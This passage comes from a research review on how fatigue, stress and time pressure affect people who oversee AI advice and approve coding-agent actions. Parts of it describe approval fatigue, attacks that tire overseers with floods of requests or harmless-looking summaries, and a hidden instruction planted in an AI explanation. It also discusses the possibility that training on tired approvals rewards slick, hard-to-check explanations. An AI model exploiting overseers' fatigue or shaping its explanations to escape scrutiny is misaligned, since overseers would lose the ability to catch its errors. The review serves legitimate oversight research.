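| Understanding | What the tool recommends and why | Gives both correctly |
| Appreciation | What happens to B if the tool is wrong | Says that B could die waiting |
| Reasoning | What might make the tool wrong | Repeats that B's pulse is steady |
| Expressing a choice | What the medic wants to do | Says to take A |

Three of the medic's four answers are good, but the medic has failed on reasoning, the criterion that oversight most depends on. If the medic can't say what would make the recommendation wrong, their approval adds almost nothing. The medic might still sound quite fit over a radio, but being able to recite a recommendation is weak evidence of understanding it, since the concussed patients in Brazil could still repeat digits.

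One bad answer doesn't prove that an injured medic can't make the decision, because an uninjured medic in a hurry might also have overlooked the age of the reading. The supervisor could read out the time of the reading and the current time, then ask again. If the medic replies that someone should take B's pulse again, they can still decide with help. If they agree that the reading is 20 minutes old but still see no reason for doubt, they can't make this decision, so somebody else should.

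The supervisor has to be careful about how much help to give. Reading out the two times makes up for the medic's poor memory or blurred sight. Telling the medic that the reading is too old to trust would make the judgement for them, and their agreement would then show very little about their own ability to judge.

The burned hand is a much simpler problem. If the medic spots the old reading and wants to stop the recommendation but can't press the button, only the last criterion is in doubt, and a colleague can press the button for them.

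## Accepting AI advice without checking it

In the most direct test, sleep-deprived people did the opposite of what many expect from fatigued or stressed overseers, which is to check advice less and approve more of it. That expectation is a sensible guess, because checking takes effort and impaired people have less to spare. A wounded medic who can't weigh up a recommendation, for example, may simply accept it.

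### A simulated life-support system at 4 a.m.

In 2011, researchers in Berlin published an experiment in which 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. The system kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within safe limits until a part, such as a valve, broke. An alarm then went off, and the student had to work out the cause and order the right repair. The repair took a minute, during which the student controlled the faulty part by hand.

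An automated aid helped the students for part of each session. For half of them it only named the fault, and for the other half it also carried out all the necessary steps once they confirmed. The aid gave no reasons for its diagnosis, but students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, valve flows and graphs, each of which appeared for ten seconds after a click.

Every student did two sessions a week apart: a day session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., and a night session from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., which began after more than 20 hours awake. Half did the day session first. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until late in the second session, when it made its first mistake. Sixteen students therefore saw this mistake during the day and sixteen at night, all after using the aid for the same length of time.

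| Measure | By day | At night, after more than 20 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Share of the needed readings that students checked | 92% | 97% |
| Average time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Self-rated sleepiness, from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |

The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis during the day had looked at only 61.5% of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine who caught it had looked at all of them. The seven had also checked less and less as the session went on, whereas at night the students kept checking at a high level throughout.

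The sleepy students seem to have been better at telling wrong diagnoses from correct ones, not just more inclined to reject advice. With the aid's help, students ordered the right repair for more than 98% of faults, with no difference between day and night. If catching the wrong diagnosis counts as a hit and departing from a correct one as a false alarm, their sensitivity was about 3.6 at night and 2.2 by day. These figures are rough because each student saw only one wrong diagnosis.

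The students also had two side tasks, logging the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking an icon to confirm a radio link about twice a minute. At night, they clicked the icon more slowly as the session went on, even while the aid was working, but their logging did not suffer. They also rated the night session as more effort.

The researchers found another drawback when they switched the aid off for the last 40 minutes. Students who had been using the version that did everything took much longer to identify faults at night than by day, while those who had been using the version that only named the fault showed no extra difficulty at night. A tired overseer with a very capable system may therefore do well until the system stops, and then be less able to take over than a rested one.

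### Protecting the main task

The Berlin researchers explained their results with compensatory control, a theory the psychologist Robert Hockey set out in 1997. According to this theory, people who are tired or stressed try harder at whatever they regard as the main task and do worse on tasks that matter less to them. The heated-plate experiment in the previous section fits this pattern, since people in pain kept up the cooking but set fewer places at the table.

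The theory doesn't settle whether checking the aid is part of the main task. In earlier work, Hockey's participants who lost a night's sleep managed faults well but sampled information in less demanding ways. The Berlin researchers could therefore see a case for either result. Tired students might check less to save effort, or check more because they worried about making a mistake.

Before the first session, the researchers told students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The students therefore probably treated checking as part of the main task, which people tend to protect when they are tired. For an engineer trying to finish a feature before going to bed, the feature is the main task and a request for permission interrupts it. Compensatory control would then predict that the tired engineer protects the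 feature and neglects the checking. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have tested it by giving equally tired people the same advice and changing only which task had priority, but it would help explain much of what follows.

The students may also have clicked through the gauges to stay awake, as they had only six faults to deal with in 40 minutes. The researchers raise this possibility, and if so, the finding would be limited to jobs with a light workload.

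The groups were also small. An exact test on the counts (7 of 16 against 1 of 16) shows that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. If one more sleepy student had followed the wrong diagnosis, the figure would be 11%, and most researchers would call the result inconclusive. An alarm announced every fault, so the experiment could not show whether tired people make more omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the automation fails to flag. Anyone who looked at all the readings could tell that the diagnosis was wrong, whereas many AI explanations don't give the overseer such decisive evidence.

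### More checking, no better answers

Clegg, Wickens and colleagues in Colorado later used the same simulator to test part of the Berlin finding. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, 49 people supervised the simulator at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. The researchers did not keep anyone awake beforehand, so they were testing the effect of the body clock rather than of a long period without sleep.

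The early-morning group inspected the gauges more often. They also took more steps to verify the aid's first wrong diagnosis than they had taken for a correct one, while the 5 p.m. group took the same number for both. This difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. The checking results resemble Berlin's, but the extra checking didn't help. Repairs were 89% accurate when the aid was right and 17% accurate when it was wrong, with no detectable difference between the morning and afternoon groups.

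Training may explain why. The Berlin students practised for four hours and then had to pass a test on finding faults by hand. Those in Colorado had a slide presentation of 30 to 40 minutes and one five-minute practice run. Overseers can only recognise a wrong diagnosis from a gauge if they know what the gauge should show. Without that knowledge, a conscientious overseer can check everything and still approve the error.

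Clegg and colleagues ran a second test that fits Hockey's theory fairly well. Participants had to steer a moving target while attending to several other things, including a red warning light. They noticed the light 85% of the time at 5 p.m. but only 64% at 5 a.m., and the gap appeared only when the steering was hardest. Steering did not get worse. People in earlier research had rated watching for such signals as the least important of the tasks.

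Tired people do rely more on advice in at least one setting. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* compared students who had been awake for 24 hours with students who had slept, using 96 students in total, and varied how competent their adviser was. The sleepless students took more of the advice, and the increase was larger for the adviser of medium competence than for the highly competent one. The difference from the Berlin result may be explained by the task. These students were making estimates and had nothing to check the adviser's estimate against, so they could only decide how far to move towards it. Perhaps tired people still check advice if they can, and defer to it otherwise. Two experiments with different tasks can't establish that, but if it is right, an explanation that includes evidence a tired overseer can look up would be better than one that offers only a confident conclusion.

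A sleep-deprived overseer might correctly accept a recommendation and then carry it out wrongly. In *Sleep deprivation and its effects on communication during individual and collaborative tasks*, which had 183 participants, people who had lost sleep were less accurate at building a model from instructions. The Berlin students who had to do the repair steps themselves were also slower at night when they first began working with the aid, while those whose aid did the steps for them were not.

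### Stress before the advice arrives

The evidence on acute stress is more limited. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes stress as an understudied factor in decisions made with AI, and it still is. In two experiments, people were put under stress and then received advice they believed came from an AI.

McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, tested 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, nearly all serving members of the armed forces. Half went through the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock interview with unsmiling judges, and half went through a non-stressful version. Cortisol and anxiety rose only in the first group. Everyone then did 100 rounds of a task in which they learned a pattern and chose the next number from three options. After choosing, they saw an AI partner's choice and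 could change their own.

Participants worked with two AI partners, which alternated every ten rounds. One was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. The researchers had told participants that both were right about 90% of the time, so they had to discover the difference from the results. McGuire and Bernkopf expected stress to make people follow the AI more and learn less from its mistakes.

Neither happened overall. Participants followed the better partner more often than the worse one, whether or not they were stressed. The paper's abstract states that stress affected reliance on the better partner, but this refers to an interaction found only in a separate analysis of the 63 men. Among men who didn't know they could earn money for correct answers, those under stress followed the better partner less than the others did, while stress made no difference among men who knew.

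If the subgroup result is real, stress caused underreliance, since these men were rejecting advice that was nearly always right. The evidence is weak because it comes from one part of a sample that was already smaller than planned, but it counts against the idea that stressed people accept whatever the machine suggests. A smaller finding was that people took longer to reject the AI's answer than to accept it. Anything that shortens the time for a decision might therefore reduce rejections more than acceptances.

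The second experiment used a much gentler kind of stress. Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, asked 36 people to read about a mild, moderate or severe COVID-19 emergency and imagine themselves in it for three minutes. Participants then made choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to stock, and could change each choice after seeing an AI adviser's recommendation.

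People in the severe group trusted the adviser less than those in the mild group (3.7 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted its advice. When choosing supplies for a group, people in the severe group accepted more of the advice, 55% against 30%, though with 12 people in each group this difference could easily be chance. One stressed participant explained, "I felt unsure of myself, so I almost always followed its advice".

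That participant's remark fits the earlier point that people can rely on an adviser they distrust, because they may trust themselves even less. But the choices had no right answers, so following the AI was never an error and the experiment could not detect overreliance. Yang and colleagues also concede that having participants imagine an emergency from a text was an inadequate way to cause stress.

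Time pressure has a clearer effect. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images with the help of an AI's estimate. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means matching it, their answers averaged 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one. The shift was small but statistically significant, and the task resembled the experts' normal work. This doesn't show how stress affects reliance on AI, since a hurried pathologist may be calm. Overseers in an emergency are often both hurried and stressed, and on this evidence time pressure is the better-supported reason to worry that they will follow the AI.

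### Not looking, and looking but following anyway

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call it *weak* automation bias when a person follows bad advice without having seen the evidence against it, and *strong* automation bias when the person has seen that evidence and follows the advice anyway. A radiologist who signs off "no bleed" without opening the scan shows the weak form. One who opens it, sees what looks like a bleed and signs off anyway because the tool is usually right shows the strong form.

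The seven Berlin students who followed the wrong diagnosis during the day mostly fit the weak form, since they had skipped more than a third of the readings. The same is true of the 120 final-year medical students who used simulated prescribing software in an experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. When the software gave wrong advice on simple cases, students made 65.8% more commission errors than without it, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

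Jovchevski and colleagues cite the pathology experiment as an example of the strong form. The experts first judged each image without the AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates they then made with it, they abandoned their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it made them larger.

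They also cite a trust game in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's past behavior. Among players who had correctly concluded from this evidence that the stranger was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when they saw advice to cooperate labeled "AI". The same advice had no significant effect when it was attributed to a human expert.

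A clearer display of the evidence might help an overseer who would otherwise not look at it, but it does much less for one who has looked and still deferred to the AI. Different impairments might lead to different problems, although this is speculation. An exhausted person who doesn't click on the gauges has the first problem, while the stressed participant who felt unsure and followed the AI was closer to the second.

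Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a person trusts an AI too much whenever their trust exceeds what the system deserves in the case at hand, however unsure the person feels. This is their reply to the objection that deference is sometimes sensible, since someone who isn't confident in their own reading and knows the tool is usually right may do well to follow it. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy but follows an AI's high-risk label, despite knowing that the AI learned from data with few such applicants.

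The reply works for the loan officer, but impaired overseers are a harder case. A radiologist who has been awake for 21 hours may be less accurate than the tool, and may know it. Deferring could then be the best choice for that patient. But an overseer who defers whenever they disagree will never stop an error. The hospital would get the same outcomes without that radiologist, so it should not count them as a safeguard.

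In real crises, it is rarely possible to tell the two forms of automation bias apart, let alone separate them from fatigue or fear. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the US Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. By their account, operators accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed errors in some of its displays. That would be strong automation bias. However, they take the case from an earlier paper and do not discuss how long the crews had been awake or how frightened they were. A crew expecting an incoming missile also has only seconds to decide and a strong reason not to wait. The case shows that people can follow a system they have reason to doubt, but it does not show that impairment made them do so.

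A 1992 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe better isolates the effect of automation. Pilots faced a simulated engine fire, and an automated checklist told some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of those pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those with a traditional checklist. The experimenters neither deprived the pilots of sleep nor measured their stress. Automated advice can therefore badly mislead rested professionals, and any effect of impairment would add to that.

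### Approval fatigue

Jovchevski and colleagues would not count an error as automation bias if the overseer had an unreasonable amount to check. This may exclude errors by many people who oversee AI agents. Agents often ask for approval before running a command or changing a file, and one working session can produce dozens or hundreds of requests. The resulting decline in attention is called approval fatigue, though it can affect even a well-rested engineer by late morning.

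Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and takes the high rate as a sign that many users are clicking by reflex. Both articles promote a feature that replaces most of these requests with an automated check.

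An overseer's approval rate alone can't show whether they are checking the AI's advice. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an automated reviewer that does a similar job for OpenAI's own coding agent. It approved about 99% of real requests and refused 90% of overreaching actions that the researchers had made up to test it. A reviewer can therefore be quite good at spotting overreaching actions and still approve nearly every request, because nearly all of them are fine.

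Planted errors are more informative. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% of testers caught it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was detectable.

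Several things could exaggerate this result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could hurt anyone. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Testers who got through 50 requests may have differed from the others from the start, for instance by working faster and reading less.

It is also unclear what changed between the early requests and the late ones. Suppose that testers refused 3% of safe commands early on, the same share that real users refuse overall. Their sensitivity would then have been about 0.9, which is poor. If they still refused 3% of safe commands after 50 requests, their sensitivity had fallen to about 0.2. But if they had become less willing to refuse any command, and refused only 0.5% of safe ones, the fall from 17% to 5% would come entirely from a change of criterion, and they would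 be as able to spot danger as before. Anthropic published no figures for the testers' refusals of safe commands, so we can't choose between these explanations. A change of criterion would be partly reasonable, because 50 harmless requests in a row are some evidence that the next will be harmless too.

Users still reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The two rates aren't a fair comparison of vigilance, because a plan is easier to disagree with: the user may simply want something else. But the gap fits the idea that people look hardest at what they regard as their main task, which here is deciding what to build, and see approving a command as an interruption.

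Poor explanations can also lead to mistaken approvals, even when the overseer isn't tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script named "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains, so even a fully alert engineer could read it carefully and still not know what the script would do.

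Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests, sometimes because they were short of time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), however, lists only as a hypothesis for future studies that developers review less closely as requests pile up. Experience may also change how people oversee agents. Anthropic's measurements, as summarised in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Someone who watches the agent and steps in when it goes wrong may be overseeing it better than someone who reads every request.

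Hospitals have a related problem called alert fatigue. Doctors who see too many computer warnings about drug doses and interactions start to dismiss them, including the few that matter. Greater trust in automation can't explain both kinds of fatigue, because the engineer says yes to the agent while the doctor dismisses the warning. A simpler explanation is that each presses whichever button lets the main task continue, which is again what compensatory control would predict.

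Attackers can exploit the habit of accepting AI advice without checking it. Similarly, a thief who has stolen a password may send the owner repeated login requests until the owner approves one to make them stop. The *Singapore Consensus* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates similar attacks on people who oversee AI agents, by wearing them out with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

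Nobody seems to have measured how approval fatigue combines with lack of sleep, injury or acute stress. The Berlin result is somewhat hopeful because the students checked the aid carefully throughout two hours of use at the worst time of night. But they dealt with about one fault every seven minutes, had been warned to check the aid and had no more important work to do. A sleepless engineer with a deadline and a hundred requests to approve has none of these advantages.

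### Training on tired approvals

A careless approval can have effects beyond the action it lets through. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that it could also make the next explanation worse. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback, and judge agents partly by how often users disapprove.
2. An alert overseer may examine a plan and refuse it. A tired one may approve it quickly as long as the reasons read smoothly.
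3. If developers treat both approvals as signs of success, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. Output of that kind makes careful checking harder, so later approvals carry even less judgement, and training continues on those.

This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever the approval they measure diverges from what they want, which is a correct action that someone has properly examined. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. They argue that it could occur, but do not show that tired overseers have caused any existing system to change in this way.

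The argument depends mostly on the second and third steps. People plausibly approve fluent explanations more readily, and earlier experiments found that explanations from language models can increase reliance without making people more accurate. It is unknown whether fluency sways tired people more than rested people. The Berlin students were harder to mislead when tired, though they had no explanation to read.

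Approval fatigue may also weaken the feedback loop that rewards slick explanations, because training can only favour one kind of output over another if people respond to them differently. An overseer who approves every request without reading it responds the same way to careful and slick explanations, so those approvals are nearly useless for training but don't reward slickness. Half-attentive overseers do reward it, because they skim and refuse whatever looks long or troublesome. If that is right, the worst feedback would come from people who are tired but not exhausted, as most people probably are by mid-afternoon.

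How much approvals matter in training also depends on the developer. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards feedback from other AI systems. This would reduce the influence of tired people, but they see it as a further reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the problem. Developers could also give more weight to whether the action turned out well, which doesn't depend on how alert anyone was at the time.

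Approvals given while tired could also affect later permissions without any retraining. Some proposed tools would use a person's past decisions to predict which permissions to grant in future. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of what the user wants. If an engineer approves forty deletions at 4 a.m., the tool could learn to stop asking about deletions. The engineer would then no longer see these requests, even once rested and able to spot a bad one.

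## How long an explanation should be

Suppose each of the engineer's forty deletion requests comes with a 150-word explanation. Reading all the explanations would take about 25 minutes, and comparing them with the database would take longer. Approving all the requests without reading the explanations would take about a minute. Shorter explanations would narrow that gap, so they are an obvious thing to try for a tired overseer, but they may leave out the one fact that would have stopped a bad deletion.

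### Length as a cost of checking

Checking pays, on average, if the harm it prevents is worth more than the effort it takes:

p × s × L > c

Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, s is the chance that checking reveals the mistake, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the effort of checking, in the same units as L. All the numbers below are invented.

| Overseer and explanation | Expected saving (p × s × L) | Effort (c) | Worth checking? |
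|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, full text | 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40 | 20 | Yes |
| Impaired, full text | 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25 | 30 | No |
| Impaired, shorter text | 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25 | 15 | Yes |
| Impaired, shorter text without the contrary evidence | 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10 | 15 | No |

An impaired overseer finds the text harder to read and is less likely to spot the mistake in it. Halving the reading effort makes checking worthwhile again, but only while s, the chance of spotting the mistake, stays above 0.3. If the writer shortens the text by cutting the evidence against the action, s drops to 0.2, and the overseer may as well approve the action without reading.

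An overseer's behaviour depends on how large p and L seem to them. After fifty harmless requests, even a rested overseer might put p at 0.02. The expected saving would then be 16 for an effort of 20, so they would stop reading. An engineer who wouldn't suffer much from the loss of customer data might act as if L were 100, and then even a check that took an effort of only 5 wouldn't seem worthwhile. Shortening the text can't do much about either problem.

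The formula leaves out the harm of stopping a correct request, and hardly anyone does this calculation before clicking. It also doesn't predict much, because its terms can be adjusted to fit any result. For example, the sleepy students in Berlin checked more at night, when checking presumably took more effort, and one could explain this by supposing that they had become more worried about mistakes, which raises L. The formula is more useful as a reminder that changing an explanation can alter s as well as c.

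In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of cost-benefit account in five studies with 731 people. Some used mazes, in which an AI suggested an exit and could highlight the route to it. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the pay all affected how much people overrelied on the AI. The researchers suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations partly because the explanations hadn't made it much easier to check the AI's answers.

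Later evidence on L is more mixed. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people with more at stake took longer to decide, as the formula would suggest. They also deferred to the AI more often when it was wrong, though this was only a trend. Still, it suggests that time spent should not be treated as proof of checking.

### When an explanation adds work

An explanation might seem to save effort whenever it is quick to read. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Beyond the Black Box*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, show mathematically how even an explanation that takes no effort to read can leave a person with more to do. Their basic model makes these assumptions:

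- The question has a yes-or-no answer, which the person can investigate by thinking, at a cost in effort.
- The AI is either sound, and always right, or unsound, and no better than a coin toss. The person knows the odds but not which it is.
- The explanation is a clue to whether the AI is sound.
- Taking in the AI's answer and explanation costs nothing.
- The person strikes the best possible balance between effort and accuracy.

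The model measures uncertainty by entropy. For someone who is a fraction q sure of an answer, it is

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. Thinking costs λ for each unit of uncertainty it removes. If thinking is worthwhile at all, the person carries on until their confidence reaches

t = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

so the more thinking costs, the sooner they stop. Fatigue would presumably raise λ, though the model's own examples are time pressure and complex tasks.

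Here is an invented case. Both answers are equally likely at the start, and there is an even chance that the AI is sound, so its answer is right 75% of the time. A perfect explanation then reveals whether the AI is sound. One overseer thinks until they are 95% sure, and another, for whom thinking is harder, stops at 80%. The model's formulas give these results:

| | Stops at 95% sure | Stops at 80% sure |
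|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, without and with the explanation | 95% → 97.5% | 80% → 90% |
| Errors from following the AI | 3.9% → 1.25% | 18.3% → 5% |
| Errors from rejecting the AI | 1.1% → 1.25% | 1.7% → 5% |
| Change in mental effort | 32% less | 56% more |

Without an explanation, the second overseer needs only a little thought to get from 75% to 80%. With it, half the time they learn that the AI is sound and can stop at once. The other half of the time they learn that it was guessing, which puts them back at 50% with the whole problem to work out. The first overseer needed a lot of thought even without the explanation, so stopping early half the time saves them more work than the explanation adds the other half.

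*Beyond the Black Box* finds that explanations can add to a person's mental burden when they are short of time, the task is complex and they doubt the AI. These conditions seem close to those an impaired overseer would face in an emergency. But the paper's model doesn't support withholding the explanation, because the overseer who has to work harder also gains the most accuracy.

Boyacı and colleagues then account for the effort of reading the explanation. Above a certain level of effort, the person does best to ignore the explanation, and they always ignore it if reading takes at least as much effort as studying the case directly to remove the same amount of uncertainty. In the maze, a highlighted route is easy to follow, but the same route in words takes 25 directions, beginning "down, left, down, left", and a reader might find it easier to solve the maze themselves.

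This work is theoretical and had no participants. Real AI systems are rarely perfect or useless, and even rested people don't balance effort against accuracy perfectly. Impaired overseers seem especially unlikely to, since sleep-deprived people often misjudge their own performance.

### How long people actually look

The experiments on reading time, length and pressure mostly used paid online participants. The researchers did not deprive them of sleep, injure them or frighten them, so they were presumably about as rested as people usually are. Applying the results to impaired overseers is therefore an inference.

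Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) compared AI explanations in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* and found that people often barely read them. The 283 participants looked at data on real Portuguese university students, such as grades and debts, and predicted who would drop out. In each of 15 cases, they made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the factors behind the suggestion as highlighting on the data table, a bar chart or a written description.

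In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. For some participants, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of those who saw it and had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% did not follow it.

These people did about as well as volunteers in an earlier laboratory version, which suggests they were trying. They got 65.5% of cases right alone and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestion, and those who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time. (People who took longer than 20 seconds scored 66.8%, probably because they spent longer on the harder cases.) The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Agreement makes p in the formula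 look small, so reading seems pointless.

It may be sensible for overseers to skip explanations on easy cases. But an overseer who has made the same mistake as the AI also sees agreement, and so has no more reason to read the explanation than one who is right.

Participants took four times as long with the written description as with no explanation, and 1.9 times as long with highlighting. The extra reading did not make people without experience of AI better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, those who read the text switched to its answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. For people with AI experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. If accepting correct advice counts as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) with the text was about 0.1 for the inexperienced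 group and about 0.4 for the experienced group.

Text may not be the only cause of the poor results, because Spillner and colleagues tested the text and bar charts in a later round than the highlighting and with a different AI model.

### Whether longer answers raise confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied length more directly. They asked 179 people online to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Each answer came as a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

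People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in the bare statements. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the chance that a participant had rated the right one higher was 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements. Guessing would give 50%.

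The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were more informative than the explanations they were given. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about 75–78% of the time. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the internal probability, so that "I am not sure" went with a low one, people became better at judging which answers to believe. A few accurate words about uncertainty seem to have been more useful than another eighty words of reasons.

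Participants' own answers to the questions did not improve, because people can know that an answer is probably wrong and still not know the right one. An overseer may not need the right answer. The engineer can put a doubtful deletion on hold without knowing what the AI should have done instead.

The experiment is less informative about experts. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers, so s was close to zero however long the explanation was. A doctor might find the error in a long explanation that would only impress a member of the public.

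*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested only 24 people, but they had more relevant experience, as professionals in fields such as finance and healthcare. They judged 15 AI answers to reasoning problems. Seven answers contained a planted error: the reasoning was sound, but the conclusion contradicted it.

| Length of the AI's answer | Wrong answers caught (95% margin) | Right answers accepted |
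|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% |

This is weak evidence for aiming for a medium length. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, so even the longest would fit on a phone screen. Friedman and colleagues sorted existing answers into thirds by word count rather than writing each answer at three lengths, so the three groups had only seven wrong answers among them. One or two unusually obvious errors in the medium group could have produced much of the gap.

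Other studies disagree about whether explanations make people overconfident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 without an explanation and 5.78 or 5.70 with one, depending on the type. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), confidence rose by 0.38 points with brief explanations and 0.49 with detailed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Length can probably inflate confidence, but it doesn't always, and the effect may be largest when people can't check the content.

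Making an explanation quicker to use does not remove the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an AI agent's work. People checking the work with it finished slightly faster overall, and clearly faster when they correctly identified an error, but they were not significantly more accurate. Their confidence rose by about half a standard deviation overall, and by 0.85 when they judged a wrong output correct. The new display seems to have lowered c without raising s.

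### Hurry and money

If longer explanations burden readers, they should do so more under a deadline. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports two of the earlier online experiments on this. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by applying a set of rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and its explanation was a single line naming one symptom derived from the rules.

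In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without a countdown timer. When the AI's advice came before their own decision, they followed poor advice 51% of the time without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had already worked with the timer kept hurrying after it was removed, which blurred the comparison. In the second experiment, each of 316 people worked either with or without time pressure for a full 20 minutes. Time pressure significantly increased overreliance when the advice came first. The explanations were only one line long, so brevity alone did not prevent overreliance under time pressure.

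In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Nikita Haduong and Noah Smith tested longer explanations under a deadline and under the threat of losing money. Their 302 online participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine, which people judge correctly only about 55% of the time without help. Each person judged 24 reviews, and the AI was correct on about half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another saw words highlighted in the review, and a third read an explanation written by ChatGPT. Participants earned 50 cents for each correct decision. On some reviews they also lost 80 cents for a wrong one, and on others they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

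With a 30-second limit, people took about 20 seconds, compared with 30 when they had no limit, even though the limit allowed them their usual time. Their accuracy dropped. Both groups with explanations also became worse at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, though these changes were not statistically clear. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it".

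The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The formula suggests why. The penalty raised L, but extra effort reveals little when s is low, and the written explanations gave readers little to check. ChatGPT wrote them to justify whatever verdict the AI had reached, so it could have argued just as fluently that the same review was genuine or fake. Without added pressure, these explanations improved people's use of the advice, but both kinds of pressure cancelled the benefit.

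Time pressure doesn't always increase reliance on AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on decision support in emergency medicine, describes earlier research in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had *more* time. They had already made an initial decision and may have needed time to reconsider it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which appears to analyse the pathology experiment in which time pressure increased reliance, also found that people relied on the AI more when they felt more confident while using it. If a long explanation raises confidence, it might therefore increase reliance even in people without time to read it properly, but nobody has tested that chain of effects.

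### Brevity, full detail and detail on demand

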